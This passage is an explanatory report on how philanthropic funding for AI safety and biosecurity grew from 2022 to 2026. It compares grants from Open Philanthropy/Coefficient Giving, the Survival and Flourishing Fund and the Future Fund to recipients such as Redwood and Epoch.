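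The change is clearer in grants to individual recipients. Redwood's 2022 grant was worth about $7 million a year, and its latest is worth more than $35 million a year. Epoch received $1.96 million in June 2022 and has now been awarded $68 million over three years.

Few people expected Open Philanthropy's AI grants to grow as much as they did. In July 2022, Grilo extended the trend in those grants to project $105 million for 2025, 50% above the forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site. The actual figure was more than three times Grilo's projection, though it covers a somewhat different set of grants.

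AI also takes a larger share of the budget than in 2022, when it received at most 12%. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts Coefficient Giving's total for all causes in 2025 at over $1 billion, so AI safety, security and fieldbuilding made up as much as 35% of it.

Biosecurity funding has grown later and more slowly. Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to it in 2024, the same amount the Future Fund had approved in its first four months. It committed $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

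The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is closer to the Future Fund in size. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* list two rounds in 2022, worth about $18 million across all causes. The Future Fund had committed more than that to AI alone by June.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round was almost twice as large, at $34.9 million, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). About $29 million of that was for AI, by one classification of the 89 recipients. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated $10 million to $20 million for the main track of the 2026 round, plus funding through other tracks.

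A funder that committed $32 million to AI today would be about as large as the Survival and Flourishing Fund was in 2025, when Coefficient Giving committed eleven times as much. In 2022, $32 million was 44% of what the largest funder in the field awarded that year.
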